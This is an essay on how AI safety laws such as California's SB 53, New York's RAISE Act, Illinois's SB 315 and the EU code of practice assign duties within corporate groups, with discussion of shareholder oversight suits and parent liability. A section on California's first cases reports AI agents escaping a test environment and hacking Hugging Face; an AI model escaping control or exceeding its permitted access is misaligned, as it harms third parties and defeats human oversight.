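When four nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026, they had to choose which companies within the corporate groups to sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Google LLC rather than Alphabet, and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence rather than their parent, which launches rockets. For Meta, it names the parent company.

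California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the important duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

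Counting affiliates' revenue stops a group from escaping the law by putting its lab in a subsidiary that earns little. If the lab earned $20 million and its sister companies earned $100 billion, the lab would still be a large developer. But the sister companies have no duties of their own unless they also train a frontier model.

| Who trained the model in a product? | Who has duties under SB 53? |
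|---|---|
| A lab in the same legal company as the product team | That company, whichever division releases the model |
| A sister company in the same group | The sister company |
| An outside developer | The outside developer |
| An outside developer, with light fine-tuning by the product team | Probably still only the outside developer |

The last row is a little uncertain. The law counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing power, but defines a developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much. A Microsoft team that lightly adapted an Anthropic model for Copilot probably wouldn't qualify as a developer.

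Even within one company, a new product doesn't always create a new duty. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. A cloud division that connected an approved model to laboratory robots could argue that it owed no new report because it hadn't changed the model.

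The law also covers only catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. The law would not cover Bard's dangerous diving advice, Meta's chatbot rules or Grok's sexualized images.

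### What SB 53 makes compulsory

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that people carry out the framework. The law doesn't require the company to name the person who decides, or to give anyone outside the business a veto. Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" might therefore satisfy the law. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

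SB 53 is stricter about timing. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators by the day it releases a new model. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases. If it had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google couldn't lawfully have waited weeks to publish its results. The law exempts sharing a model with others mainly to develop or evaluate it. It would be hard to argue that this exemption covers a model anyone can use, but a company might claim it for a limited trial like Microsoft's in India.

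A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a division recorded a shortened test as complete, this exception might protect headquarters when it announced in good faith that the company had tested the product. It wouldn't excuse the shortened test, because the exception covers only statements, and failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation. Headquarters therefore has some reason to find out what its divisions did.

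Large developers must let staff who handle the risk of serious incidents report dangers and violations anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning could then reach the board without passing through the head of a division. The channel covers only those staff, so an ordinary product engineer who noticed a missing test might not be able to use it, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

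The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. In the invented example, a division gains $4.5 million from a safety test that costs $20 million. If skipping the test were certain to bring a $1 million fine, the gain from testing would rise to $5.5 million. With the original $10 million fine, it would rise to $14.5 million, which is still less than the test costs, so the division's decision wouldn't change. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

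### New York adds a regulator and Illinois adds audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it has the same computing threshold as California's law and also counts affiliates' revenue. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but that limit is unlikely to exclude many major models.

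New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the act alongside the state's attorney general. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining large companies from the inside. It is unclear whether the new office will get enough staff who understand AI.

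New York's fines are small too. Amendments reduced them from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state. The audits partly make up for the lack of outside checks in the voluntary commitments. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will mostly examine what that framework covers, so a clean audit could reveal nothing about a cloud division's products if they are outside the framework.

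### California's first cases

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk (Fortune, 2026). Its second allegation, about the Astra releases, was that OpenAI hadn't published the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

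SB 53's reporting rules didn't cover a much more serious incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. Under the final text, a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm.

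California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

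Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct. These orders could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

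California is suing both OpenAI's operating company, which trains the models, and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. The same approach could work against a large corporate group, since the unfair competition law applies to businesses generally, whether or not they trained a model. A product division that lied about its safety tests could therefore break that law even if it had no duties under SB 53. The courts haven't yet ruled on the claims against OpenAI.

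### Europe's code and the people it asks for

The European Union's AI Act also puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft's framework has the same threshold, so a lightly adapted model in Copilot falls below it in both cases.

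The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about who should do what inside a company:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the management of severe risks.
- The executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and assign parts of that responsibility to managers of particular products.
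- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run the business activities that create the risk.
- Internal audit or a similar function checks whether the whole arrangement works, with outside help where appropriate.

This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended, with a board committee above them. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. If a group fully complied, its product managers would know which risks they answered for, and somebody without a launch target would be watching them. But the code doesn't require the risk officer to have a veto.

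When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed all three chapters, on safety, transparency and copyright. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and Alibaba wasn't on the list. Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the act, so Meta has to show in some other way that it manages severe risks.

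The EU's fines are large enough to matter to headquarters. They can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission gained the power to impose them in August 2026. For a company with $400 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $12 billion, while SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 80 seconds of revenue. A $12 billion fine would affect every division's budget, as the asset cap did at Wells Fargo, although the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first or minor breach.

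### When shareholders can sue directors

Company law offers another way to enforce these promises, because directors are responsible for the whole corporation, not just its lab. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it.

The duty comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. He also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win. Under later Delaware rulings, shareholders must show that directors made no effort to set up such a system, or set one up and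 then knowingly ignored it.

For years, judges dismissed most of these lawsuits early, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Three people had died after Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

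In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly, and treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors continue. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience.

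Neither ruling makes these cases easy to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just bad judgment, and they usually need to find evidence of it before they can question anyone under oath. A board that holds regular safety meetings and believes misleading reports will normally avoid liability. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people its product harmed.

A diversified group might also be harder to sue than Blue Bell. Ice cream was Blue Bell's whole business, whereas Amazon's directors could say they also had to oversee warehouses, advertising and much else. But these groups now tell investors that AI is central to their future, which makes it harder for them to call AI safety a side issue.

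SB 53 may help shareholders here. Delaware judges are far more willing to hold directors responsible for tolerating illegal conduct than for taking a bad business risk. Breaking a voluntary framework used to look like a business risk. SB 53 now requires large developers to obey their frameworks, so a director who received a quarterly report of skipped tests and did nothing would be ignoring a possible violation of law. A 2023 Delaware ruling about McDonald's held that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so the head of a product division could become a defendant too.

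Delaware's rulings don't bind every group. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before bringing this kind of suit. At a company as large as SpaceX, a 3% stake would cost billions of dollars.

### What happened when parents became harder to sue

A parent company usually doesn't have to pay for harm its subsidiary causes. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent isn't liable for the cost of cleaning up toxic waste merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary that polluted. The government must show that the parent abused the separation between the two companies or ran the polluting plant itself.

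Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this ruling in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) to measure how a parent's legal exposure affects pollution. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held parents liable fairly readily, for example if they had exercised control over the subsidiary, while others gave parents more protection. The ruling therefore changed the law much more for subsidiaries in some parts of the country than in others.

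Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed at the two groups of subsidiaries, using the toxic releases that plants report to the federal government. Suppose emissions rose from 100 to 102 where parents gained protection, and fell from 100 to 95 where the law barely changed. The estimated effect of the ruling would be 7, the difference between 102 and 95. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the ruling, so anything else that changed only in the affected regions around 1998 could distort it.

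They found that subsidiaries of better-protected parents increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on equipment and methods that reduce pollution, rather than from higher production. The effect also varied with how close a subsidiary was to insolvency and how its parent paid executives. Both make sense, because a nearly bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage it causes, and some pay packages reward executives for successful risks without penalizing them as much for failures.

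This is the best available evidence that the law of corporate groups affects how careful a business is. It measures conduct across many companies, whereas most evidence about AI comes from a few scandals. It also fits the formula in the hypothetical example, since the parent's share of the harm fell and its subsidiaries spent less on prevention.

The finding applies best to groups that keep AI in a separate company, as SpaceX does, and less well to Search and Cloud, because Google LLC can't limit its liability for its own divisions. Pollution is also easier to trace than most harm from AI. Industrial plants report their emissions, and investigators can often identify a chemical in the soil, but a court might struggle to establish that a particular model helped someone plan an attack. If victims can't prove the cause, making the parent liable will change little. The 5% to 9% figure is also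 an average for routine pollution, so we can't use it to estimate how much a change in liability would affect the chance of a rare catastrophe.

Under *Bestfoods*, a parent risks liability if its own staff run the operations that cause the harm, so lawyers may advise headquarters to stay out of a subsidiary's operations. That advice would conflict with the evidence from the Navy and Wells Fargo, where safety depended on people outside the business being able to intervene. Legislators could avoid the conflict by making the parent responsible whether or not it intervenes, as the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order did for privacy in Meta's businesses.

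### Do these laws produce anything besides paperwork?

A company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing documents, and Meyer and Rowan would expect many of those documents to have little effect on daily work. Worse, the law penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is the safest. California could seek a fine if Meta treated its published 80% standard for a biological weapons test as a commitment and missed it, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" performance.

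Defenders of the law reply that published documents are useful because the claims in them can be checked and shown to be false. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so investigators may be able to compare what it told the public with what it knew.

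The reply is right about specific claims. A chief executive who signs a statement that every model passed a certain test has a reason to ask each division for the results, since a false statement could bring a fine, a lawsuit from the state and questions from shareholders. But that reason is weaker when nobody is likely to check the statement, and for now small outside groups do much of the checking. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because OpenAI had published one precise enough for a breach to be identified.
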